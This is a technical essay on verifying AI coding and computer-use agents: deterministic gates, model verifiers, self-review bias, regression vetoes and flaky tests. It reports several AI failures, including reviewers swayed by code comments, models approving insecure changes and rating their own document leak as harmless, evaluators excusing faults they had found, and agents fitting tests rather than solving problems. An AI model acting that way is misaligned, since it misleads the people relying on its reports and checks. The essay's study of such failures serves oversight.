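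Suppose every edit passes its own tests, but together the edits break three tests that read the old timestamp format. VReAct then sends the work back to the plan, because the mistake was in how the plan combined correct edits. Ordinary code enforces the verdicts and limits the retries. If one edit keeps failing, the run stops, keeps the work that had already passed, and reports which edit failed and at which level.

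The timestamp case is only an illustration. Afoud and Wu ran their pilot with a small model on questions that take four linked lookups to answer, and they built only the top and bottom levels. Each main configuration attempted five questions twice. An ordinary agent and one with an added planning step both failed to answer in all ten attempts. Every run reached a step limit or was cut off by the model's provider. With deterministic checks, the agent answered correctly in eight of ten attempts and declined to answer in the other two. Adding a planner to that version reduced the score to one in ten, which Afoud and Wu attribute partly to the missing middle-level verifier.

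This is weak evidence for deterministic checks. The second attempt at each question reproduced the first exactly, so the eight correct answers come from four questions. The checked versions also had a rule that blocked repeated tool calls, and the unchecked agents failed largely by repeating one call. Afoud and Wu acknowledge that this rule alone may explain the difference. The gates do seem to have had some effect of their own. They rejected 24 results, and in eight of those cases the agent came back with a different answer that passed.

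Their more lasting point is that determinism "buys repeatability, not correctness". In one question, the agent had to find the continent where a certain person was born, the Italian navigator who explored that continent's east coast for England, and the navigator's son. The agent correctly placed the person's birth in Guadalajara, Mexico, but then picked the wrong navigator and from him arrived at James Cook. Every gate passed each result because it was non-empty, of the right type and present in the documents. Running the gates again would have passed the same wrong answer.

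### Fast checks in the loop, slow checks at the gate

Checks take time, and an agent may need them after every edit. Suppose the shop's full test suite takes 20 minutes, its billing tests take 15 seconds, and the agent makes 60 edits. Running the full suite after each edit would take 20 hours, while running only the billing tests would take 15 minutes. If the gate then runs the full suite and rejects the work twice before passing it, those three runs add another hour.

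The agent can use the billing tests to check each edit quickly, but the full suite must decide the outcome because the billing tests don't cover the admin tool. The harness should set the list of tests for the gate, since an agent allowed to choose may well pick the ones it has already been running. If the full suite runs only at the end, a failure could come from any of the 60 edits. Running it at each commit is a reasonable compromise, and would take two hours in total for six commits.

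The order of the checks also matters. Afoud and Wu run the free ones first and call a model to judge the work only after those pass. In the shop, a file that doesn't parse should fail within a second, before the full suite runs. Output also costs money, because the model has to read it. In *The Unexpected Effectiveness of One-Shot Decompilation with Claude*, Lewis describes a build script that limits its output for this reason.

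### Whether the final gate should be deterministic

According to Bhardwaj and colleagues, the prevailing advice among harness builders is to verify work with linters, type checkers, parsers and test suites instead of asking a model whether it looks right. Heumann's first month is a good argument for this, because a comment in the code could persuade his reviewing agent, which can't happen with a byte comparison.

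A deterministic gate also handles repeated submissions of the same work better than a judge whose verdicts vary. Suppose such a judge wrongly passes a particular piece of bad work one time in ten. If the worker submits it ten times and the verdicts are independent, the chance that it passes at least once is about 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰). A deterministic gate that rejects the work once will reject it every time. But a hole in the gate also stays open, so a worker that finds one can use it on every run until somebody repairs the gate.

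One objection to deterministic checkers is that many requirements can't be checked this way. No program can settle whether an error message is helpful or whether a new feature is worth the complexity it adds. Bhardwaj and colleagues answer that requirements which sound like matters of judgement usually reduce to something a program can test, and every gate in their collection of 69 loops is such a test. For example, "The release notes should be complete" could become "every merged change has an entry". That check is useful but narrower than the original requirement, because notes that nobody can understand would pass it.

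When a criterion can't be reduced to a deterministic check, Bhardwaj and colleagues let a model judge the work and require it to pass the deterministic gate as well. The model may reject good work, but it can't let through anything the gate would have stopped, even if the worker persuades it. Criteria the gate can't check, such as whether an error message is helpful, still depend entirely on the model.

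Deterministic checks can be written for some of the faults that a model catches. In Afoud and Wu's pilot, an agent once submitted a placeholder, three dots in brackets, as its final answer. The placeholder passed all seven answer gates, but the model judging the answers caught it. A gate for the same fault then took three lines of code. Afoud and Wu suggest using a model heavily while building a system, writing a gate for each fault it repeatedly catches, and keeping the model at run time for questions about meaning.

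## Language models as verifiers

Suppose the shop's new invoice page shows the right totals and passes every test, but lists each refund before the original purchase. This may confuse customers, and no deterministic checker will flag it. The shop can ask a person or a language model to review the page.

### What the verifier sees and does

A model used as a verifier usually gets its own instructions and conversation. The developer still has to decide what it sees, which tools it has, whether it is the same model as the worker, and what happens when it rejects the work.

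To judge the invoice page, the verifier needs the request and the page. The worker's explanation of the layout could persuade it that a confusing page is deliberate, as code comments persuaded the reviewer in Heumann's game project. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) splits the job among six model roles and restricts what each can see. The role that writes the acceptance criteria sees the task and a few facts about the starting files, but not the worker's answer or finished files. This stops the worker from narrowing the goal to something like "the provided tests pass".

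Without tools, a verifier can only read, as Claude Code's goal evaluator does with the conversation. One with a browser can open the invoice page, request a refund and look at the result. Sun and colleagues compared the two approaches on recorded attempts at tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1. On the 36 tasks where some of the five attempts had passed the official tests and others had failed, a verifier that ran its own checks ranked a passing attempt first 30 times. The same model did so 24 times when it scored only the written record, and most of those scores were so close to 0.5 that tiny differences decided the ranking. The comparison may slightly favor the verifier that ran checks, because a passing attempt that tied for first also counted.

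Huang and colleagues found that less bad work got through when a reviewer could block it, but the worker must also be able to use the reviewer's feedback. Lee and Choi (2026), in *CANDID*, studied small models that operate a desktop computer. When a verifier rejected one model's claim that it had finished and explained why, the model repeated the claim 73.4% of the time, and 75.9% of the rejected attempts still ended in failure.

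Lee and Choi instead had the harness request four more proposals for the next action whenever the worker proposed stopping. The worker could stop only if all four proposals were also to stop. For OpenCUA-7B, where this was the only change, success on a set of desktop tasks rose from 27.2% to 31.1%. The method works only if the worker's proposals sometimes differ. When Qwen3-VL-8B proposed stopping, its further proposals were all to stop in 88% of cases, so Lee and Choi didn't use the rule with it.

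### Anthropic's planner, builder and evaluator

Anthropic's March 2026 harness used a model to verify whole applications. A planner wrote the specification, a builder wrote the program, and an evaluator agreed a contract with the builder for each stage and judged the result. InfoQ's *Anthropic Designs Three-Agent Harness Supports Long-Running Full-Stack AI Development* identifies the engineer behind it as Prithvi Rajasekaran of Anthropic Labs, who had noticed that agents confidently praised their own work even when it was plainly mediocre.

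The evaluator controlled a web browser and clicked through the running application as a user would, and it also tested the server and the database. It then scored the stage on product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. Each criterion had a minimum score, and the stage failed if any score fell below its minimum. If the harness had averaged the scores instead, a level editor that looked good but didn't work could have passed.

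Rajasekaran gave the harness and a single agent, both using Claude Opus 4.5, the same one-sentence request for a program that lets users make retro video games. The single agent's program looked plausible, but when he pressed play, the characters appeared on the screen and did not respond to the keyboard. The harness's version had a playable game, although his character sank into a platform and was then blocked by a wall too high to jump.

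The harness took about six hours and cost about $200, according to AI Engineer. Anthropic says this was more than 20 times the cost of the single agent. The evaluator found faults that ordinary tests had missed. In one case, the server's rules for matching web addresses to functions were in the wrong order, which could have broken the program in production even though the unit tests passed.

This is a case study with one run of each kind. The harness also had a planner, which called for many more features, and the single agent did not have a $200 budget. The comparison therefore can't separate the evaluator's contribution from that of the planner or the extra computing.

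Early versions of the separate evaluator found real faults, then dismissed them as unimportant and approved the work. They also tested superficially and missed subtler bugs. Rajasekaran read the evaluator's logs and changed its instructions to correct judgements he disagreed with. After several rounds he found its grading reasonable, though it still missed small layout problems and bugs in features deep in the application. He found it far easier to make a separate evaluator sceptical than to make a builder critical of its own work.

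These changes brought the evaluator closer to one engineer's judgement, but Anthropic doesn't report how often the final version wrongly approved or rejected a stage. The early failures suggest that an evaluator that finds a serious fault should not be able to excuse it. The evaluator could list the faults and their severity, and ordinary code could then fail any stage with a serious one.

### Checking claims while the agent works

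Sun and colleagues take the final decision away from the models in this way. Their verifier can also check an agent's claims during the run, so that the agent doesn't build on a mistake for hours. For the shop, it would work like this:

1. The worker submits a claim, such as "every refund equals the amount charged to the card".
2. One model lists the conditions that would make the claim true. Another looks for cases the conditions get wrong, such as a refund that meets all of them but has the wrong amount.
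3. Other models propose a test for each condition, run it, and review whether the test was sound.
4. Ordinary code combines the results into a verdict. A crashed or unavailable check never counts as a pass.
5. If a test disproves the claim, the worker receives the counterexample, for instance an order with two partial refunds.

The worker continues while the verifier checks its intermediate claims, but it must wait for a verdict on its final claim. The verifier judges that claim against criteria drawn only from the task. On two of the three benchmarks, a worker that tried to stop without a verdict had to resume work, up to three times.

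The researchers ran the same agent with and without the verifier:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Solved by the agent alone | Solved with the verifier | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, advanced mathematics | 12 | 8 | 11 | 3 | 0 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, command-line work | 87 | 63 | 73 | 16 | 6 |
| CyberGym, triggering known security bugs | 50 | 37 | 45 | 11 | 3 |

Across the three benchmarks, the verifier gained 30 tasks and lost 9. If it made no difference, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about one time in a thousand. Because each task was run only once in each arm, some of the gains and losses are still luck, and the verifier may have caused some of the losses by rejecting correct work.

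The runs with the verifier also took about ten times as long. Sun and colleagues didn't test an agent with the same extra time but no verifier, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from the checks rather than from more work. The verifier used the same model as the worker, so the improvement didn't require a different model.

On one FrontierMath problem, the agent's answer was wrong by about one part in 10¹⁵, too little for an ordinary numerical check to detect. The verifier showed by algebra that the answer was wrong, and the agent corrected it.

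The verifier also found a gap in a benchmark's tests. One Terminal-Bench task required a fast program to calculate a property of a matrix, a grid of numbers. A submitted program had received full marks, but the verifier tried 4,083 inputs and found a two-by-two matrix for which the program broke the task's accuracy condition. The official correctness tests had missed the fault because they included only one matrix of each size. A team can add a counterexample like this to its deterministic gate, which will catch the fault without a model.

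The verifier still approved some wrong work. One task asked for the fifth most similar document in a collection. The verifier approved the worker's answer because it matched the worker's own recorded calculation, which was wrong in the same way. A stronger model avoided that mistake, but both models approved a repaired database after checking it against the worker's own repair. Both also rejected a correct program because it used a standard Python module that the task hadn't listed.

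### Leniency towards one's own work

The simplest verifier is the worker itself, asked at the end of the conversation whether its work is correct. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) measured how this setup affects the answer. In the study, models wrote code changes for real software issues and rated how likely each change was to be correct. The model gave its rating in the same reply, in its next reply, or in a new conversation where the user presented the code.

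When models rated code in a new conversation, a randomly chosen right change scored higher than a randomly chosen wrong one 99% of the time. This fell to 92% when the model rated the code in its next reply and 89% when it did so in the same reply, mainly because models raised their ratings of wrong code more than their ratings of right code.

The effect was sometimes much larger. In one test, comments hidden in the code tricked models into writing insecure changes. The models were up to five times as likely to approve these changes when the conversation presented the code as their own. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation, but 0 when it had just leaked the documents itself.

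The bias came mainly from the model seeing the work as part of its own earlier replies. Telling a model in a new conversation that it had written the code made little difference, and more reasoning didn't reliably reduce the bias.

In the coding tests, the bias mostly disappeared when models rated code that other models had written, even if the conversation presented that code as their own. A verifier tested on stored code from other models may therefore perform better in testing than it will when it reviews its own code. The experiments used short tasks and models no newer than GPT-5, so the size of the effect in long runs with current models is uncertain.

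Models may also prefer the kind of work they produce. Earlier research summarised by Khullar and colleagues found that models favour their own outputs because they prefer text that is predictable to them. Starting a new conversation may not remove this bias, because the work still has the model's style. Rajasekaran found that his separate evaluator still tended to be generous to work by language models.

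### A fresh conversation or a different model

*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) compared a model's reviews of its own work in new and existing conversations. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces (code, tutorials and presentation scripts), Song planted five errors in each, and the same model then looked for them. Song scored the reviews with F1, a measure that rewards finding real errors and penalises false alarms. Reviews in a new conversation scored 28.6% and single reviews in the original conversation scored 27.1%, a difference too small to show which is better. Adding a second review in the original conversation scored only 21.7%, mainly because it found fewer of the planted errors.

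This is a much smaller benefit than Khullar and colleagues found, but Song tested the model on planted errors, not on mistakes it had made itself. That would tend to hide any leniency towards its own mistakes.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), a follow-up experiment, added reviewers from other developers. The best of them, GPT-5.4, did not score significantly better than Claude in a new conversation, but the two found partly different errors. One review by Claude and one by another model together found 56.7% of the planted errors, compared with 42.7% for two new reviews by Claude. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 were not significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the improvement may have come from using a better reviewer rather than combining different ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, did no better than Claude.

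Both studies have a single author and problems with their records. Song excluded one run after discovering that 92% of its reported findings appeared word for word in the script that created the results file, and could not fully verify the other Claude reviews. The results justify testing a second model, but not assuming that it will help.

There is stronger evidence that a different model isn't enough by itself. Cuadron and Gupta had ten models review pairs of implementations, one right and one wrong, and the models did little better than chance. The four Claude models, two GLM models and Kimi K3 accepted between 77% and 95% of the wrong implementations. The three GPT models were stricter, but rejected between 41% and 58% of the right ones. Depending on the model, reviewers judged both implementations correctly in only 4% to 19% of the pairs.

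Models did badly here but well in the experiment by Khullar and colleagues. One likely reason is that the agents on BOBA-Bench had nearly always run tests before submitting their work, which would have removed many obvious mistakes. The measures also differ, because a model can rate correct code above incorrect code and still set its pass mark in the wrong place.

Different models also share many mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the overlap was greater between accurate models and between models from the same developer. According to Song's summary of the research, two models that both got a question wrong on one leaderboard chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found a similar pattern between general language models and models built specifically to make judgements. The language models repeated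 nearly all of one judgement model's confident errors, so combining the two kinds brought little benefit.

Running the verifier in a new conversation is therefore the sensible first step, since it takes little effort and avoids a known bias. Giving the verifier tools is probably the next step, because Sun and colleagues got a better verifier that way without changing the model. A different model is worth adding if it catches mistakes in the team's own work that the first one misses.

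### When both verifiers must approve

The shop will probably want a model to judge its invoice page, in addition to running the deterministic comparison with the old invoices. It could require both to approve, or accept the work if either does. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that requiring both can't increase false accepts, however bad the model is.

The proof starts with a fixed collection of work, with each piece marked right or wrong before either verifier sees it. Let *A* be the wrong pieces that the deterministic gate accepts, and *B* the wrong pieces that the model accepts. If both must approve, the harness accepts only the wrong pieces that are in both sets:

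```
wrong work accepted = A ∩ B, which is never larger than A
```

The number of wrong pieces in the collection hasn't changed, so the false-accept rate can't rise. For right work the reasoning runs the other way. Let *C* be the right pieces that the gate rejects, and *D* the right pieces that the model rejects. The harness now rejects everything in either set:

```
right work rejected = C ∪ D, which is never smaller than C
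```

The false-reject rate therefore can't fall, and it will rise if the model rejects any correct work that the gate accepts. If either verifier may approve alone, both results reverse, and bad work that the deterministic gate rejects can still pass if it is persuasive enough for the model to approve it. The software by Bhardwaj and colleagues allows only the rule that both must approve, and reports an error if someone configures another.

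The proof doesn't say how much a second verifier will help, which depends on whether the two make the same mistakes. Suppose each wrongly accepts 10% of wrong work and wrongly rejects 10% of right work:

| How their mistakes overlap | Wrong work that both accept | Right work that at least one rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1% | 19% |
| Always on the same cases | 10% | 10% |
| Never on the same cases | 0% | 20% |

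In the first row, the chance that both verifiers accept a piece of wrong work is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. In the second row, adding a second verifier doesn't help because both accept the same wrong work. Real pairs will usually fall between these rows. If the model accepts half of the wrong work that the gate lets through, the chance that both accept a piece of wrong work is 0.1 × 0.5, or 5%.

A team should measure that last percentage by collecting faulty work that its gate has passed and checking how much of it the model catches. Testing the model on all faulty work could overstate its value, since the gate would have stopped the easy cases anyway. Agreement between verifiers is also a poor substitute for known answers. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) notes that methods for estimating errors from agreement usually assume independent mistakes, so they fail when models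 share them. For the same reason, adding more judges helps less than it would if their mistakes were independent.

The proof covers verdicts on a fixed set of work, but a rejection inside a loop changes the work. If the model wrongly rejects a good invoice page, the worker may replace it with a worse one that both verifiers accept. The customer then gets a worse page even though the gate's false-accept rate hasn't risen. This risk is greatest when a rejection gives no reason. On BOBA-Bench, such rejections led agents to break other things. A harness can reduce the risk by keeping the earlier version and requiring the verifier to name a specific fault.

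### When a verifier is worth its cost

Rajasekaran was already trying to simplify his harness when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. The new model could build for more than two hours without dividing the work into stages, and some tasks that had needed the evaluator were now well within the builder's abilities. Anthropic reports that the evaluator had become "unnecessary overhead" for these tasks.

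There is a good case against keeping a model verifier permanently. A capable worker already tests its own work, and a verifier built on the same model may miss the same errors. The verifier also costs money, slows every run and sometimes rejects correct work. A team could spend the same money on a better worker or additional deterministic tests. Each new model also makes more tasks routine, so a useful check may become wasteful within months.

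Rajasekaran's own results also include a case where the verifier still helped. Using Opus 4.6, he asked for a browser-based music production program, and the run took about four hours and cost $124. The program looked impressive, and the builder had tested its work before handing it over. But the evaluator found that users couldn't move clips along the timeline, and later that the record button switched on without recording anything. The evaluator could operate the controls but couldn't hear the music, which people found poor.

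Rajasekaran concluded that an evaluator is worth its cost when a task is beyond what the current model does reliably alone. He didn't publish error rates on either side of that boundary, but the reasoning is sound. The cost of a fault matters too, as a made-up example for the shop shows. Suppose a model verifier costs €5 a run, catches 60% of faulty pages, and wrongly rejects 10% of good ones, each of which costs another €5 to recheck:

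| Chance that the page is faulty | Cost of releasing a fault | Average saving per run | Average cost of the verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | €500 | €60 | €5.40 |
| 1% | €500 | €3 | €5.50 |
| 1% | €4,000 | €24 | €5.50 |

In the second row, the worker is reliable enough that the verifier costs more than it saves. The worker is just as reliable in the third row, but a fault is expensive enough to justify the check. The gate can stay even if the model is dropped, because the comparison with the old invoices costs almost nothing to run.

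It is hard to know which row applies. Rajasekaran first cut his harness back drastically and couldn't match its earlier performance, so he began removing one component at a time to see what changed. The shop could similarly test the verifier by letting it review finished pages without blocking them, and counting the real faults it finds. A short trial won't be enough, because even if the verifier finds no faults in 100 runs, the rate of faults it can catch could still be as high as 3%. At €500 a fault, that would be worth €15 a run, nearly three times the cost of the verifier.

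## Blocking changes that break what already worked

The comparison with the old invoices protects one thing the shop already did correctly. A real shop would have hundreds of such checks, and an agent that fixes one part of the program can break another.

### Why counting passes is not enough

Let *P* be the set of checks that passed before a change, and *P′* the set that pass after it. The regression veto compares the two sets:

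```
admit the change  if  every check in P is also in P′
task is done      if  the change is admitted
                  and every required check is in P′
```

Suppose the shop has 200 checks, of which 150 pass, and the developer asks an agent to repair the other 50. The agent's first change fixes 13 checks and breaks 5. A rule that counts passes would accept the change because the total rises from 150 to 158. The veto blocks it because five members of *P* are missing from *P′*. If one of those five is the invoice check, the 13 repairs don't help the customer with the €4,000 bill. Once the agent restores the five and keeps its repairs, 163 checks pass and the veto allows the change, but the task isn't done because 37 required checks still fail.

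A new version can score higher overall while doing worse on many individual tests. In *One Verdict Is Not Enough*, Huo, Wan and colleagues (2026) compared two versions of a program that tests whether a video model can tell possible events from impossible ones. Accuracy rose from 48.5% to 51.1%, so a gate that only required accuracy not to fall would have accepted the new version. But results got worse on 114 tests and improved on 100. The number of correct verdicts fell from 228 to 226, and accuracy rose only because fewer tests produced a clear verdict. The revision was deliberate, but whoever approved it would still need to know which results had changed.

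Zhang (2026), in *AgentDevel*, applied a looser veto to new versions of an agent. Each candidate attempted the same tasks as the current version, and the gate checked which tasks had gone from pass to fail. One candidate fixed 42 tasks but broke 28, and the gate rejected it despite the net gain of 14. Progress continued after this rejection, with the next three candidates together fixing 55 tasks and breaking 10.

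When Zhang removed the gate in a test on web tasks, the regression rate rose from 3.1% to 14.8%. These figures are partly circular because Zhang counted regressions on the same tasks the gate used to make its decisions. The final score on unseen tasks was slightly higher without the gate (35.0% versus 34.2%), so the results don't suggest that a veto raises average performance. A veto protects people who rely on what would have broken, a benefit that an average doesn't measure.

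### The procedure

A harness can apply the veto to a series of changes like this:

```
baseline = checks that pass on the current code
for each proposed change:
    copy   = current code + the change
    passed = checks that pass on the copy
    broken = baseline - passed
    if broken is empty:
        current code = copy
        baseline = passed
    else:
        discard the copy and tell the worker what broke
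```

Because the harness tests a temporary copy, nobody else builds on a change before it passes. When the harness admits a change, it adds the newly passing checks to the baseline, so the next change can't break them. This matters in long runs because a baseline recorded only at the start would not include tests from the agent's own earlier requests. On BOBA-Bench, Cuadron and Gupta found that when a later request broke a passing test, the broken test was usually one of these.

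The subtraction in the fifth line also treats a check that didn't run as broken. A gate that only looks for failures would accept a change that deleted a test or stopped the test runner halfway. *Silent Success* (2026) describes a release gate that passed for two weeks while evaluating only six of its eight cases. The repaired gate compares the number of cases it evaluated with the number that exist, and fails if it can't determine a result. On its next run, it again evaluated only six of the eight cases and rejected the release.

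Checks that already fail stay out of the baseline, because they can't show whether a change broke anything. Google's repair agent FlowAgent similarly ignores tests that were already failing in the repository, according to *Catching Developers in the Flow* (2026). The shop's 50 failing checks therefore can't catch regressions until somebody repairs them.

### A branch that always passes

Software teams used this kind of veto long before agents existed. In *Not Rocket Science Rule* (2014), Graydon Hoare, the original designer of the programming language Rust, describes a project he worked on with Ben Elliston at Red Hat around 2001. The team was spread over several time zones, and even a short-lived bug in the shared code caused serious problems. Elliston, who called the idea "not rocket science", worked with others to build a system that would "automatically maintain a repository of code that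 always passes all the tests". Customers took their copies only from that repository, and engineers could start each day from code that worked.

Hoare was later dismayed to find that few teams did this. Many used continuous integration, in which a server tests the shared code often, but in the wrong order. Some accepted a change first and tested it afterwards. Others tested each change separately and then merged it, which misses conflicts between changes. Suppose one of the shop's agents renames a function and updates every call to it, while another agent adds a new call under the old name. Each change passes on its own, but the combined code doesn't compile.

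Hoare wrote a small program called bors to close this gap for Rust. After a reviewer approves a change, bors merges it with the latest main branch on a temporary branch, and test servers check the result. If the tests pass, bors moves the main branch forward to the exact version tested. If they fail, it discards that version and posts the failures. According to his documentation, if somebody moves the main branch during the tests, bors reports an error instead of merging, since nobody has tested the new combination.

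When every test passes, *P* contains the whole suite, and Hoare's rule and the veto are the same. They differ for a project like the shop's, where 50 checks fail. Taken literally, Hoare's rule would block every change until one repaired all 50, while the veto lets the agent repair them a few at a time.

The trading firm Jane Street, in *Making never break the build scale*, values the rule because it protects programmers from bugs that a machine could easily have caught. The rule limits speed, because changes can't enter the main branch faster than the tests run. If the shop's suite takes 20 minutes and changes are tested one at a time, at most 72 can enter in a day. A team running many agents may need to test changes in batches and separate them only when a batch fails. Hoare accepts that some suites are too slow to run on every change, but argues that people spend much more time on bugs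 they discover later.

### Sixteen agents and a C compiler

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (February 2026), Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic described a project in which 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all the code for a C compiler from scratch, while a person wrote the checks. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, the agents produced 100,000 lines of code for just under $20,000. The compiler can build Linux for three processor families and passes 99% of most compiler test suites.

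Each agent ran in an endless loop much like Ralph. Its prompt was to keep going until the work was perfect, but nothing in the loop tested for that, so no agent could end the project by announcing success. One agent did end its own loop by accidentally running a command that killed it. No agent was in charge of the others. Each claimed a task by writing a small file to a shared folder, then worked on its own copy of the code, merged the other agents' changes and sent back the result.

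Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests and the rest of the agents' environment. He writes that the verifier has to be "nearly perfect", because otherwise Claude will solve the wrong problem. He gathered compiler test suites, wrote scripts that built open-source programs with the new compiler, and designed new tests when he saw the agents make mistakes.

He also had to design the test program for agents with limited context and no sense of time. It printed only a few lines and saved the rest to a file. A fast option ran a random 1% or 10% of the tests, because agents would otherwise spend hours on them. Each agent got the same sample on every run, so it could recognise a regression, and different agents got different samples. A 10% sample has a 90% chance of missing any particular broken test, so the gate still needs a full run.

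The agents got stuck when they began compiling the Linux kernel. A test suite has hundreds of separate failures to work on, but the kernel was one large task, so all 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini solved this with a new harness that used the GCC compiler as an oracle. It compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with Claude's compiler. If the kernel worked, the fault wasn't in the files Claude's compiler had handled. If it broke, the harness could recompile some of those files with GCC and try again. This let agents fix different bugs in different files at the same time. Some faults appeared only when Claude's compiler handled two particular files together, and finding those pairs took a further search.

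Near the end of the project, the agents frequently broke existing functions when they added new ones. Carlini responded with an automated testing pipeline and stricter enforcement so that new commits couldn't break existing code. The project is good evidence that long runs need a way to block commits that cause regressions, but it doesn't show how well blocking works, because Carlini doesn't say how many regressions there were before or after the change.

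Enforcement also didn't make the remaining problems easy, because blocking a bad change still left the agent to find a good one. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these problems without full success, and reports that new features and bug fixes often broke something. The compiler's output for one early stage of starting Linux on ordinary PCs was over 60 kilobytes, above Linux's limit of 32, so the compiler calls GCC for that stage. Even with all optimisations on, the programs it compiles run less efficiently than those GCC compiles with all optimisations off.

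The headlines about autonomy left out much of the human work. InfoQ's *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* quotes one observer's objection that an engineer had to "constantly redesign tests" and build pipelines when agents broke each other's work. That fairly describes what Carlini did and the work a verifier requires.

The tests also shaped the compiler. Chris Lattner, who built the widely used C compiler Clang, reviewed the code in *The Claude C Compiler* (2026). He called the compiler real progress and compared it to what a strong undergraduate team might build early in a project. But several design choices suggested to him that the agents had worked towards passing tests instead of finding general solutions. For example, the compiler seemed to have the parts its tests needed hard-coded, instead of reading them from the system's header files,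 which describe the functions programs can call. Lattner concluded that it wouldn't work well far beyond its test suite.

Shape of Code's *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler* (2026) found that the compiler also accepts many programs it should reject, such as ones that declare two variables with the same name in the same scope. The post attributes this to training data made up of valid programs. Compiling real projects wouldn't have exposed the fault, because their code is also valid. The veto protects only behaviour that some check covers, so an agent can break or omit the rest without being stopped.

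### Regressions over repeated maintenance

Benchmarks of repeated maintenance measure how often agents break working code when nothing stops them. *SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used 100 pairs of versions from real Python projects. The versions in each pair were on average 233 days and 71 commits apart, and agents had to bring the older one up to the newer one. In each of up to 20 rounds, one agent studied the failing tests and wrote at most five requirements, and a second agent changed the code. The second agent could not run or edit the tests.

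Most of the 20 models in the study avoided regressions in fewer than a quarter of the tasks. Only two, both Claude Opus models, avoided them in more than half. The study dates from March 2026, and newer models would probably do better. An agent that can't run tests is also more likely to break them. But the loop kept every change, including those that broke something, as a run without a veto does.

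SWE-CI's main score measures how far the number of passing tests has moved from the starting version towards the target. The shop's first change, which raised the total from 150 to 158 against a target of 200, would score 8/50, or 0.16, even though it broke five checks. The regression figures come from a separate measure, which a team would also need in its own reports.

In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied how earlier failures affect later work. They built 100 sequences of three tasks and ran every second and third task twice, once on the original developers' code and once on the code the agent had left. They tested five agent systems with two models each, which produced 1,996 pairs of runs.

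| Starting code in the agent's version of the task | Pairs | Fully successful on developers' code | Fully successful on the agent's own code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some earlier tests fail | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% |
| All earlier tests pass | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% |

Full success here means passing the new task's tests and all earlier ones. The gap in the first row follows partly from this definition, because an agent that inherits a failing test has to repair it to succeed. But agents that inherited a failing test also solved the new task itself 7.6 percentage points less often. In one sequence, an agent wrote faulty code for splitting text into lines, then reused the same logic in its next task.

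The second row supports a veto more strongly. When all the earlier tests passed, agents did about as well on their own code as on the developers' code. Pan and colleagues conclude that agents should make sure earlier tests pass before considering a change complete.

A regression veto alone wouldn't achieve that, however. The agents had solved only about 43% of the first tasks, so many of the failing tests they inherited had never passed. The veto would have let this unfinished work through because it broke no passing tests. To catch it, the verifier must also decide whether each task is complete.

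### Protected fields on a screen

Agents that operate software by clicking and typing can also damage things, but a calendar or chat program has no test suite for the harness to run. *Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of postponing a briefing by a day. The agent must change the calendar entry and the team announcement but leave a flight booking alone.

Their system, TaskVM, stores the values the user wants (the desired state), the facts that must not change (the preserved state) and what the applications currently show (the observed state). A task is valid only under two conditions:

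```
observed state satisfies the desired state
and
observed state satisfies the preserved state
```

After the agent reports that it has finished, the task stays open until a separate verifier confirms from fresh screenshots that the briefing has moved and the flight details haven't changed. The verifier also requires visible evidence that the agent made the change, so the agent doesn't get credit for a value that was already correct.

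In a trial of 36 tasks, TaskVM met every condition in 21, compared with 18 for an ordinary screen-using agent and 17 for an agent that planned first. All three used the same model. These differences are small enough to be due to chance. The largest gap was in reaching the right final values, so the trial provides little evidence of how much protecting other fields helped. TaskVM took 2.2 times as long as the ordinary agent.

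The method checks less than a test suite does, because its verifier can check only what the screen displays and protects only the facts on its list. Running a program's existing tests produces the baseline automatically, but for on-screen tasks someone has to think of each fact to protect, such as the flight.

A coding harness can undo a change by discarding a copy, but a screen-using agent acts on live applications, where changes are harder to undo. Yang and colleagues therefore sort actions by whether the agent can reverse them, can only compensate for them (for instance, by sending a message that corrects an earlier one), or can do neither. A completed payment may belong to the last group. The harness needs to check such actions before allowing them, because a later veto can't undo them.

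### Checks that fail at random

The veto relies on each check giving the same result every time it runs on the same code. Many checks don't, perhaps because they depend on timing, a network or random numbers. Programmers call these flaky tests. Even slight flakiness can block many good changes when every check has a veto. Suppose the shop has grown to 1,000 baseline checks, and each fails at random once in 1,000 runs. The chance that a good change passes all of them is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the veto would block about 63% of good changes.

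The usual remedy is to rerun failed checks. *The Vocabulary of Flaky Tests in the Context of SAP HANA* (2026) describes how the developers of a large database rerun a failed test three times and accept it if any run passes. This removes nearly all the false alarms, but it also lets through real faults that appear only some of the time. Suppose a change introduces a bug that charges a customer twice when two payments arrive together, and the check for it fails in half its runs:

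| Reruns allowed after a failure | Good changes blocked | Chance that the double charge gets through |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 50% |
| One | 0.1% | 75% |
| Three | About one in a billion | 94% |

One rerun does almost all the good in this example, and the other two mostly help the bug.

The figures assume that checks fail independently, which is too simple. *Systemic Flakiness* (Parry, Hilton and colleagues, 2025) found that 75% of flaky tests belonged to clusters whose tests tended to fail together, with an average of 13.5 tests per cluster. If the shop's checks failed in groups of ten, the veto would block about 10% of good changes instead of 63%. But reruns would help less, because a check that fails during a network fault will probably fail again if it is rerun before the fault clears.

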